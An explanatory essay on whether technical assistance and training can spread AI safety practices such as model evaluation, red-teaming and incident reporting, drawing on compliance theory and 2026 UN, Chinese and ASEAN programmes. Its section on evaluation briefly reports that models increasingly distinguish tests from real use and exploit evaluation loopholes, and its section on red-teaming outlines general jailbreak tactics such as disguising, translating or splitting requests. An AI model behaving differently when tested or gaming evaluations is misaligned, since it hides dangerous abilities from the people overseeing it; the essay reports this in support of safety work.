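# Technical assistance as a way to spread AI safety practice

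## What is technical assistance, and what would it spread in AI safety?

Technical assistance is training, tools, equipment or expert advice that one party gives another to help it do something it could not do, or do well, alone. Governments and international organisations have offered it for decades in fields such as nuclear safety, public health and cybersecurity. It is newer in artificial intelligence, where governments, UN bodies and publicly funded institutes train officials, share software for testing AI models and set up cooperation centres. Most of these providers cannot penalise anyone who ignores what they teach. It is unclear whether such help can change how people build, buy and run AI systems, and most of the evidence comes from the older fields.

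The question depends on a few terms that a restaurant kitchen can illustrate. A food-safety trainer who lends the kitchen a thermometer and helps the cooks start a fridge log is giving technical assistance. If she also teaches the head chef to train new staff, so that they keep up the log after she leaves, she is doing capacity building, which is assistance meant to leave a lasting ability behind as well as complete a task. Reading the fridge temperature twice a day and writing it down is a safety practice, a concrete routine that lowers risk. Cooks also expect one another to wash their hands after touching raw chicken, and think badly of a colleague who doesn't. This is a norm, a shared expectation about how an actor ought to behave, and it can hold without a legal penalty. Enforcement is a penalty, or the credible threat of one, that somebody else imposes for not following a rule, as when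 an inspector fines the owner or closes the kitchen.

The trainer and the inspector may want exactly the same log, but only the inspector can penalize the kitchen if it stops keeping one.

Technical assistance is often modest in practice. For instance, the UK government's *Commonwealth nCSIRT capacity building programme self help guide* collects lessons and materials from workshops on running a national computer security incident response team, the group a country calls on when someone attacks its computer systems. Participating countries can choose whether to use the guide. Enforcement would look more like the measures that the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed as gaps in how Britain handles AI: statutory powers to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop.

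The latest United Nations proposal is closer to training than to enforcement. In November 2026, at the close of a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he wants member states to develop within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country put these into practice, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The list includes no penalties. Three days earlier, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation,"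 and described a framework that countries could use to build their own national safety infrastructure, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### The practices, and who might take them up

Most of what a trainer in AI safety could pass on falls under five practices.

Model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The tester writes a fixed set of questions or tasks, runs the model on them, scores the answers by a rule chosen beforehand, and keeps the set to test the next model. Evaluation is difficult and getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. The evaluation methods taught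 now may therefore need replacing soon.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. The red-teamer asks for something the model ought to refuse, then tries again by disguising the request, translating it into another language, or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. The result is a list of attacks that worked, whereas an evaluation produces a score that people can compare across models. The two overlap a good deal in practice, since a successful attack can become a question in a later test set.

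Incident reporting means writing down what went wrong, or nearly did, and passing it to people who could suffer the same failure. According to Xinhua, Guterres argued that openness about serious incidents and near misses lets countries learn from one another and not face the same dangers alone.

A risk framework is a document that sets out in advance which dangers an organisation will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. They also noted that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law.

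Safeguards against misuse are measures to stop people from doing harm with a model that works as intended: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for abuse. AI safety practices depend on each other. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that they would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, so the companies added safeguards before releasing them. Without the tests, they would have had little reason to add those safeguards.

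Several kinds of organization could receive technical assistance. Ministries buy or license AI systems for citizens to use. Regulators supervise how others use these systems. Testing institutes examine models for governments, and several already work together in NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Companies could also receive assistance, both those that deploy models, such as a bank with a customer chatbot, and the much smaller number that build the most capable ones.

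Some technical assistance helps regulators enforce rules. Even a regulator that can impose penalties will struggle to show that a company broke a rule about testing if nobody on its staff can test a model. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says that where governments lack the capacity to enforce rules, those rules "govern on paper without providing safeguards in practice".

The builders of advanced AI already have most of the safety expertise. According to Dickinson's *AI explained*, a UN News summary of the July 2026 report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, AI companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology. The United States and China together hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, and companies in those two countries develop most of the advanced models. Many developing countries depend on systems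 they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. The panel's later brief on capacity, covered in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), lists three options for such a country: use an existing system, run or adapt an openly available model, or build its own. If it chooses either of the first two, its officials can learn to test, restrict or reject the model, but that does not give them a say in how the developer trained it.

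### Five steps of adoption

"Adopting" a safety practice can mean anything from attending a talk about it to cancelling a launch because of it, so it helps to split adoption into five steps.

1. Hearing of the practice: people in the organisation know that it exists and what it is for.
2. Being able to do it: they have the skills, tools and access to carry it out without outside help.
3. Doing it once.
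4. Doing it routinely: they carry it out whenever the occasion arises, with no outsider prompting them.
5. Keeping to it when it is costly: they still do it, and act on the result, when that means delay, expense or embarrassment.

Testing a model in a local language before a ministry deploys it is a practice that can illustrate every level of technical assistance. Models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, allAfrica reported. Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text to train on, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's work. A chatbot that declines a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language its developers hardly tested. Ministries are buying AI tools for local languages.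 Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools in September that recognise Arabic dialects, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026).

Suppose a labour ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about unemployment benefit. Most claimants write in a local language, often in dialect, and the model comes from abroad.

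At the first step, an official hears the panel's advice, which Boechat also relayed, to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services. She agrees and tells her colleagues, but the chatbot project goes on as before.

The second step takes more work. The ministry needs a test set, say 300 questions that native speakers helped to write, with the spellings people actually use, some sentences that switch between two languages, and some requests that the chatbot should refuse. Somebody who knows benefit law has to supply the correct answers, and two or three people who mostly agree with one another have to score the replies. The ministry also needs access to the version of the model that the public will use, which the supplier may not provide. Much of this takes labour and local knowledge rather than advanced computer science, so a foreign trainer can teach the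 method but probably can't write the questions.

The chatbot gets its first real test in the third step. It might answer nine in ten questions correctly in English but only six in ten in the local language, and invent a filing deadline. The ministry would then send the chatbot back or limit it to the topics on which it did well.

At the fourth step, the test has become routine. The ministry repeats it when the supplier updates the model and runs it on the next system it buys. Testing is in the budget and the purchasing checklist, and it continues after the official who took the course changes jobs. The panel wants guardrails both before and during deployment, and a single test before launch covers only the first.

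On the fifth and top step, a ministry will postpone a launch if the product fails its tests. Suppose the minister has announced a launch date and the chatbot fails its tests two weeks before it. If the ministry postpones, it is on the fifth step. If it files the results and launches anyway, it was only on the fourth, though nobody had known that. A ministry whose tests have never delayed anything might be buying good products, or it might be testing without acting on the results, and an outsider will have trouble telling which.

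The steps don't always come in order. A consultant can run the test for the ministry and leave its staff still unable to run it themselves. That is technical assistance without capacity building, though it looks like success on a list of completed projects. Another problem is surface adoption, where an organisation takes on the visible form of a practice, such as a strategy or an office, without its function. For example, our imaginary ministry could publish a language-testing policy and appoint a testing officer but never test anything.

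Training and tools act directly on the first two steps, and a trainer can usually bring about the third in person. The last two, if they happen, come after the trainer leaves.

### The shortage that assistance is meant to fill

The case for assistance starts from a shortage of people and institutions able to do this work. Gill said before the summit that many countries lack the computing power and talent to develop AI, and also lack the capacity to test models from elsewhere and prepare for incidents such as security breaches. eTrade for all reported that Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Digital Futures Lab in Goa, called the "lack of oversight capacity" one of the least-discussed divides in AI.

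Gill backed his point with figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which reports that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association. Gill said that low-income countries have six teams, but the report counts countries, so its figure leaves out additional member teams in the same country and any team that never joined FIRST. The Bank took the figures from its own earlier note on these teams, *Digital First Responders* (de Salins and Collett, 2024). The teams deal with computer security in general and were not set up to test AI models.

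FIRST membership is still worth counting. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that national teams often gain international recognition by joining networks like FIRST. But FIRST also admits companies. SecurityBrief Asia put its membership at more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, including Google, Airbus and Samsung. The Bank's wording doesn't make clear whether the 500 are FIRST members. If they are, some of the gap reflects where large companies have their headquarters.

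The ratio of 500 to six should be replaced with a comparison of countries with countries. According to FIRST's figures for 2024, cited by the World Bank (2025) in an account of its cybersecurity work, 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa had at least one operational team, as did 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa. Together, that is 15 of 48 countries, or just under a third. The shortage is real, and AI makes it more dangerous. The Bank reports that AI can cut the time needed to find an unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes. Even before AI could do this, a ransomware attack in 2022 led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

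Figures on AI oversight are scarcer, and the most useful ones come from a group of mostly rich countries. Boechat reports that 83 percent of OECD members have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. Even governments with money and staff have more often created an office than required the checks. The 39 percent figure also covers only rules, and a ministry that is required to assess a system may still be on the first step of the ladder.

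## Why might help change behaviour that nobody can compel?

A ministry that has never tested its chatbot may not care whether it works, or may care but have nobody who knows how to check. An outsider sees the same thing in both cases. Technical assistance can teach staff to write tests, which a fine can't do, but it won't make an indifferent minister postpone a launch. Scholars of international law have long argued about a very similar problem, because countries also sign up to rules that nobody can force them to keep.

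### Countries that couldn't do what they promised

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that governments rarely break treaties on purpose. Officials are short of time, so they tend to follow an existing rule rather than weigh its costs again. Governments don't have to sign treaties they dislike, and most officials feel some duty to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can prove this by counting cases. For example, it is hard to score the compliance of Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They took a general willingness to comply as a working assumption, and looked for explanations of violations other than deliberate disobedience.

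Governments sometimes fall short of a treaty because it is vague or because the change it requires takes years. The most important explanation for technical assistance is that a government may lack the capacity to do what it promised. How plausible this is depends on the promise. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to change what power companies and drivers do, and for that it needs laws, technical staff and money. Most AI safety practices are more like cutting sulphur emissions, because somebody has to learn how to do something new and then do it.

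Chayes and Chayes's best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and requires its members to report how much they consume each year. Four years later, only about half of the members had reported in full. A group of experts found that the great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which couldn't produce the figures without technical help. The members and the secretariat then worked hard on the problem, with some success. This evidence is convincing, but the case is an easy one. Governments give up very little by reporting these figures, so they probably had no strong reason to refuse once they were able to.

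Scholars call this the managerial theory of compliance because it treats a broken rule as a problem to manage. Someone finds out what went wrong, explains the rule again if necessary, and supplies whatever is missing.

### Changing what people want

Capacity building helps people who already want to comply, and persuasion might work on those who don't. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm can spread through both groups. A few committed people begin by persuading governments one at a time. Henry Dunant, who helped found what became the Red Cross, and his colleagues had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. If enough governments agree, others start to imitate them, partly to look legitimate and partly because their leaders want to be well thought of. Eventually people follow the norm without discussing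 it.

Campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in twenty countries. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, including some where no domestic movement was pressing for it. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all countries have adopted them, which today would mean about 64 of the UN's 193 members. They illustrated the figure with suffrage and the ban on land mines, but said that nobody could yet explain why norms tip or predict when they will.

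Which countries join also matters. A country is critical, in their account, if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France had produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 counted for more than support from a country that had never made or used them. The ban spread even though the United States refused to join, so a norm can survive without one critical country. The absence of a critical country may matter more for AI, because companies in two countries develop most of the advanced models. If sixty ministries begin to test their chatbots, testing may become normal among ministries without changing anything for the developers.

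Training can persuade people even when the trainer only means to teach a technique. Doctors learn to value life above all else while they learn medicine, and Finnemore and Sikkink argued that professional training generally passes on values in this way. An official who has spent two weeks finding ways to make chatbots fail may come away thinking that it is sloppy to launch one without testing it, and she will still work in the ministry after the trainer has left.

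The clean-up of the Mediterranean suggests that experts can persuade governments to create new institutions without getting them to stop the harmful behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink cited a study by the political scientist Peter Haas, which found that ecologists had persuaded governments around the sea to create new agencies for the clean-up and staff them with like-minded ecologists. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) called the same clean-up an embarrassing failure, because governments had reached agreement by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution had increased.

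Persuasion can also provoke the people who stand to lose from it. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, discussed a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which an international institution announces that a government is breaking a norm. The announcement may rally supporters of the norm, but it also alerts those who profit from the current policy, and they may defend it hard enough to cancel the gain. A public campaign for testing before release could have this effect on companies in a hurry. A quiet course for civil servants probably wouldn't, though it would also apply less pressure.

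### Regulators who train one another

A foreign trainer can't fine a company, but the official she trains may be able to. Slaughter's *A New World Order* (2004) builds a theory of global governance on this fact. It describes networks in which regulators from different countries meet, exchange information and teach each other their methods. No member can give the others orders, but each can apply what she learns using the full legal powers of her own office.

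The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, began reaching out to foreign regulators in the early 1980s. By the time Slaughter wrote, it was training hundreds of them a year. One regulator told the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whose research Slaughter drew on, that this spread the "regulatory gospel" of American securities law. When a foreign agency lacked the legal powers to follow the American model, the SEC generally asked it to obtain them from its legislature. The SEC acted partly out of self-interest, since its own job is easier when regulators abroad have compatible rules.

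Raustiala used network effects, an idea from economics, to explain why a common approach appealed to the foreign agencies. Just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, a common approach becomes more useful to a regulator as others adopt it, because they can exchange information and help with each other's cases. This gives even a weak agency a reason to adopt the approach without being threatened.

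Slaughter conceded that there was no good evidence on how far countries' rules had converged, or how much the networks had contributed. Somebody would have to collect it country by country. A regulator may learn the American approach thoroughly and then reject it because it doesn't suit her country. Slaughter called this informed divergence. A trainer who counts only adoptions would record it as a failure.

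Slaughter (1997), in *The Real New World Order*, had suggested that networks like these might solve many of the most pressing international problems. The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more doubtful. In Opinio Juris' *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), he argued that regulators answer to domestic interests, so their networks do well where those interests already align, as in reducing delays when several countries review the same merger, but struggle when someone has to lose. The Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors, set standards for the capital that banks must hold to absorb losses. Capital levels rose worldwide in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually got their national regulators to apply the standards more loosely, and the Committee could do almost nothing about it.

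Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), which defends networks, lists the same bank capital rules among their achievements. Both assessments may be right, but about different years. A trainer who surveyed bank regulators in 1993 would have been able to report a success.

Common tools work more simply, by making one method the easiest to use. An official who has to write rules on an unfamiliar subject could spend a year studying what other countries do, but copying a handbook from a respected institution is quicker and easier to defend to her superiors. A Carnegie Endowment (2000) event summary compared the practices that regulators share to free software from the internet.

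Slaughter took her examples from the World Bank. The Bank wrote procurement guidelines for its own use, then helped the UN's trade law commission with a model law that more than twenty countries have used to draft their own. But the Bank also put its guidelines into every loan agreement, so governments that wanted loans had a reason beyond convenience to follow them. The Bank's handbook on preventing pollution is closer to a case of influence through publication alone. Neither example shows that the cheapest method was also the best, and a poor safety test could spread just as easily if it came free with good instructions.

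### Did the agreements ask for much?

Downs and colleagues accepted that countries mostly keep their agreements and that penalties are rare. They denied that this makes penalties unnecessary.

They asked the reader to imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district without cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras, which had lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they commit to, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that the treaties required little.

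Downs and colleagues measured a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires a country to depart from what it would have done anyway. They modelled how depth affects the need for punishment, using two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other one does. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. With the payoffs they chose for illustration, a cut of 5 percent holds if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs, but deeper agreements need stronger penalties whenever each side would gain by cheating.

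In some of their historical cases, training would not have helped. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, Japan built a ship 95 percent heavier than it had announced, though its shipbuilders knew how to calculate a ship's weight. Fishing agreements are less clear-cut, because a poor country might struggle to pay for monitoring catches, but the main violators were often rich countries that could have done it. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

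This suggests a rough test, which neither side spelled out, based on who breaks the rule. Most of the countries that failed to send in their ozone figures lacked the skills to do so, so help was a sensible response. When experts break a rule too, ignorance probably isn't the reason, and a leading AI company that skips a safety test is unlikely to have done so because its staff lacked training.

Chayes and Chayes had answered part of the objection three years before Downs and colleagues made it. They acknowledged that compliance can be worthless. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. But they argued that a weak agreement can lead to stronger ones. In 1985, governments signed an ozone convention that obliged them to do little more than cooperate on research and policy. Two years later, in the Montreal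 Protocol, they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out by the same date. On this view, an undemanding first agreement brings governments together, and they ask more of each other as they learn more about the problem.

Downs and colleagues interpreted the same history differently. They cited research suggesting that polluters had been willing to cut emissions anyway, and most of the cuts came before countries had ratified the Protocol. The Protocol also restricts trade with non-members, so its record can't show whether help alone is enough. Downs and colleagues found that where agreements became steadily more demanding, as in world trade and European integration, enforcement grew too.

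They conceded, though, that new ideas, technologies and prices had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They objected that policymakers know little about how to change preferences deliberately, but know at least roughly what a penalty does. So the managerial theory is well supported where a practice is only a small burden once people know how to do it, and much less so where it remains a heavy burden even for people who know exactly how.

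### Copying the form

Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study why some governments stay bad at carrying out their own policies, described how a practice can seem to spread when it hasn't. They called this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless snakes that are protected because they have evolved the colours of venomous ones. If donors reward having an anti-corruption commission, a government can collect the reward with a commission that never investigates anyone. This surface adoption can last for years, because the donor has a project to report and the government has something to show.

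A norm that spreads by imitation is especially prone to superficial adoption, because a government that adopts a practice to look respectable needs only the part that others can see. Legal tests of compliance can have the same weakness. Chayes and Chayes noted that a state may count as compliant once it has passed the right laws and regulations, although building a regulator that works is much harder.

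Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews also warned against giving a weak organisation demanding tasks before it can handle them. If a trainer leaves a six-person ministry with a risk framework designed for a large AI company, the staff may well adopt the whole document and be unable to carry out most of it, when they might have managed a single test.

### What help changes, in numbers

An example with invented units helps show which practices assistance could spread. Suppose a full evaluation of a chatbot costs a ministry 10, with 6 going to know-how it lacks, such as how to design a test and score the answers, and 4 to staff time. The evaluation brings a benefit of 5, mostly from catching errors that would have led to complaints. Without help, the ministry would lose 5 by testing, so it doesn't test. If a trainer supplies the know-how free of charge, the cost falls to 4 and the ministry gains 1.

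Now suppose that the chatbot fails, and that it would cost the ministry another 50 to delay the launch.

| What the ministry does | Benefit | Know-how | Staff time | Delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without help | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Tests with help | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Tests and delays without help | 5 | 6 | 4 | 50 | −55 |
| Tests and delays with help | 5 | 0 | 4 | 50 | −49 |

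The help is worth 6 in both cases, but it changes the decision only in the first, where the loss without it is 5 rather than 55. In general, free know-how can change a decision only if the loss without it is smaller than what the know-how would have cost.

The prediction is that assistance will spread practices that people skip because they don't know how to do them or can't afford to start, such as writing a local-language test set or setting up a form for reporting incidents. Assistance alone probably won't spread practices that people skip because they would lose heavily by following them, such as postponing a profitable release or publishing an embarrassing failure. On the five-step ladder of adoption, it could bring an organisation to routine testing but no further. Evidence against the prediction would be trained organisations often accepting costly delays, with no threat of a penalty,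 when similar untrained ones didn't.

In this example, a ministry that means to act on what it finds may still avoid testing. If it expects a one-in-ten chance of failure, it has to subtract a tenth of the 50, or 5, from its gain of 1, which leaves a loss of 4. A ministry may also gain more by adopting testing only on paper. If it can publish a testing policy for 1 and earn goodwill worth 3, it gains 2, which is more than the 1 it gains from an evaluation with free training.

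Enforcement would instead penalise the ministry for launching a chatbot that has failed. If the ministry keeps the 5 whether or not it acts on the result, it saves 50 by launching the chatbot anyway. A penalty would have to exceed 50 to deter it, or 100 if there were only an even chance of getting caught.

Persuasion could have the same effect without a penalty, by getting the ministry to count harm to other people, most of which it has so far ignored. Suppose the faulty chatbot would do 200 of harm to claimants through missed deadlines and lost benefits. An official who gives their losses a quarter of the weight she gives the ministry's own would find launching and delaying equally bad, and if she gives them any more weight she will delay. This requires much less than complete altruism, but it depends on the harm being large compared with what the ministry loses by waiting. If the chatbot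 would do only 60 of harm, she would have to give the claimants' losses more than five-sixths of the weight she gives the ministry's to choose delay.

A norm of waiting could further reduce the weight a company must give to the harm before waiting is worthwhile, because part of its loss from waiting is business that goes to rivals who don't. If the rivals wait too, the company might lose 10 instead of 50, and with 200 of harm at stake, it would break even by giving that harm a weight of just one-twentieth. But each company would then do best by releasing early while the others waited, which is the same temptation that Downs and colleagues found in tariffs.

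## Who offers AI safety training and cooperation centres, and what do they teach?

Free training can change what a ministry does only if it teaches skills the ministry lacks. For example, an official who suspects that a benefits chatbot invents deadlines needs to learn how to write test questions and score the answers. A course in AI capacity building may teach her that, or it may teach her to write letters with a chatbot, run models on servers or draft a national strategy. Course descriptions from the large international programmes of 2026 mostly cover these other subjects. The organisers talk about safety more often at summits than in these descriptions.

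### The UN's network of centres

With support from the UN, governments are building a Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. A body that advised Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended it, together with a scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, a former member of that body, explained the reasoning at a session in India in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). He said the panel would supply evidence and the dialogue would bring all countries together, but some countries would not understand AI's risks and opportunities well enough to take part. The network would help them catch up. The dialogue's first meeting in July supported his concern. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined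 any discussion on AI before.

Saudi Arabia and Kenya made the first call for members, and by February fourteen countries had nominated institutions. Six are African (Kenya, Senegal, Ethiopia, Rwanda, Guinea and South Africa) and five are Asian (India, China, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan). The other three are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. India chose the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and Brazil chose two federal universities.

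At a workshop in Dakar in January, six centres adopted a framework for working together and planned a blueprint for countries that have no centre yet. They also began an "offer sheet", on which each centre lists the services it can provide to the others. The network can therefore spread model testing only if a member offers to teach it. The members were still revising the sheet in February.

One member already teaches on a large scale. Abdurrahman Habib, who leads a UNESCO centre in Saudi Arabia, described its Women Elevate programme, a 26-hour online course spread over five or six weeks. It ends with AI-900, an introductory Microsoft certificate. In its first year, 6,000 women from more than 86 countries took the course, and Habib said that 89 percent of students finish it. That can't mean 89 percent of everyone who registered, because 29,000 women did and only about a fifth of them took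 the course. The rate is still good for those who got a place, but it measures only whether they passed an introductory course, and Habib gave no figures on how they used the training at work.

The centre also offers the course to women in public service, and more than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry have taken it. Some of them may have to approve an AI system. An introductory course could help them ask better questions about it, but they would still need to learn how to build a test set and judge the results.

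Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras and a member of the UN's scientific panel, said capacity building should include the "capacity to use AI to do whatever you want to do better". This is a sensible aim for countries where few people use AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, against 28.8 percent in the Global North, according to Boechat. But a network could fully achieve this aim and still leave its members unable to test AI systems.

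### The scientific panel's advice

The panel emphasises testing more. The General Assembly approved its forty members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the panel's mandate includes helping to improve capacity building, according to the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The panel reviews research and publishes advice but doesn't train anyone. It released a brief on capacity building on 22 November, the day before the summit in Bridgetown.

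According to UNIN's summary of the brief, counts of computing power, models and people trained are incomplete measures, because a country also needs expertise, relevant data, working institutions, and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems. Yet the number of people trained is the figure that providers publish most often, and governments set targets in the same way. Morocco, for instance, aims to train and certify 200,000 people in AI by 2030, Boechat reported. That target does not show how many of them will learn to test models.

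The panel also said that data and the rules for managing it can be reused more than anything else a country invests in, but currently attract the least investment, Xinhua reported. It was referring partly to data for adapting models to local languages, which it said countries can do at modest cost. The argument applies equally to test data. If a labour ministry pays native speakers to write 300 questions for testing a chatbot, it can reuse most of them on the next one, and a health ministry can borrow the method and perhaps the questions that mix two languages. A donor who wanted to support safety practice directly could pay for such a set and check afterwards whether anyone had used it.

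### What Bridgetown asked for

At the summit on 23 November, participants issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. They urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, as Global Issues reported beforehand, so nobody is obliged to invest.

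Participants wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, but the most concrete proposal Xinhua reported was to share computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would set up regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models, so that every country had a basic level of access. A testing institute could use such a pool, since it has to run a model many times to evaluate it, but so could a start-up with no interest in safety. Whether the pools help with testing will depend on who gets to use them.

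Guterres said the summit could strengthen every country's capacity to check whether AI systems work safely in local contexts, and he has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, allAfrica reported. The fund could pay for the training that the network's centres offer each other. He leaves office at the end of December, so other people will have to raise the money.

Two leaders wanted to set conditions for AI companies as well as provide assistance. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that companies selling a government access to an AI model should have to let it cut off that access in an emergency. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to a set of AI security principles before entering a market. Barbados may find it hard to impose such a condition alone, because a supplier could do without so small a market.

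### China's training places and centres

On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). Two programmes described at the session in India, Women Elevate and India's ITEC, had higher targets. ITEC is a general training programme that has taught officials from 160 countries since 1964.

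| Programme | Places | Average per year | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITEC (India) | About 10,000 every year | 10,000 | Nearly 400 courses taught in person, some of them on AI |
| Women Elevate (Saudi Arabia) | 25,000 over three years, as a goal | About 8,300 | One introductory AI course, taught online |
| China's pledge | 5,000 over five years | 1,000 | AI training and seminars |

Places in different programmes aren't equivalent, since a seminar may last an afternoon while ITEC pays for people to travel to India, but averages still give a sense of scale. If China divided its places evenly among 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. That could be enough to train a small testing team in every country within five years, if the courses taught testing, but far too few to make much difference to how a whole civil service uses AI.

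Xinhua's report of the pledge doesn't include a syllabus or mention safety. Xi also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC). The word "application" suggests that the centres will mainly help people use AI.

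Courses on using AI can also teach people to test it. Xi said that China would help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI-based early warning system for dangerous weather. The system is meant to protect people from storms rather than from faulty AI, but a weather service that adopts such a system should compare the system's forecasts with past storms in its own region before anyone depends on them, which would be a model evaluation. A good course on using the system would teach forecasters to do this, though they might not think of it as AI safety.

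The day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries. China proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country formally announced that it would join until the signing. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai, and China says it will promote international cooperation and the global governance of AI. That description is broad enough to cover both safety training and trade promotion. Brazil has joined both this organisation and the UN's network, so governments don't appear to see the two as alternatives.

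### Southeast Asia's more direct attention to safety

Malaysia led the creation of an ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired ASEAN in 2025. Gobind Singh Deo, the minister responsible, said at another session in New Delhi that he wanted a lasting institution, so that work on AI risks would continue after governments change, and enough expertise to anticipate the risks of the next generation of AI. His most immediate concerns were online fraud, scams and deepfakes (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026).

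Gobind also said that countries need the ability to enforce standards, which will otherwise look strong only on paper. His view that cooperation isn't enough carries more weight because he had just helped to found a cooperation network and had reason to praise cooperation. But he described what the network should achieve without saying which skills a government official would learn by taking part.

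At the same session, Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice president for digital and AI, came closer to describing practical training. He wanted to connect developing countries with large technology companies whose red teams use AI to attack the companies' own systems. An official who spent a week with such a team would probably learn more about how models fail than from a course on principles. But the company might also want to sell its products to her government, which is a reason to have somebody independent teach part of the course.

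The OECD teaches governments how to make AI policy. *From dialogue to delivery* (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops that OECD staff held in Bangkok on the organisation's AI Policy Toolkit, with support from Japan and the United Kingdom. The toolkit helps officials list the AI policies they already have, choose priorities and look up what other countries have done. Participants wanted to know which measures to take first, and whether the toolkit could help ministries coordinate. Because this training covers governance rather than technical testing, it can lead a government to require a test that none of its staff can carry out.

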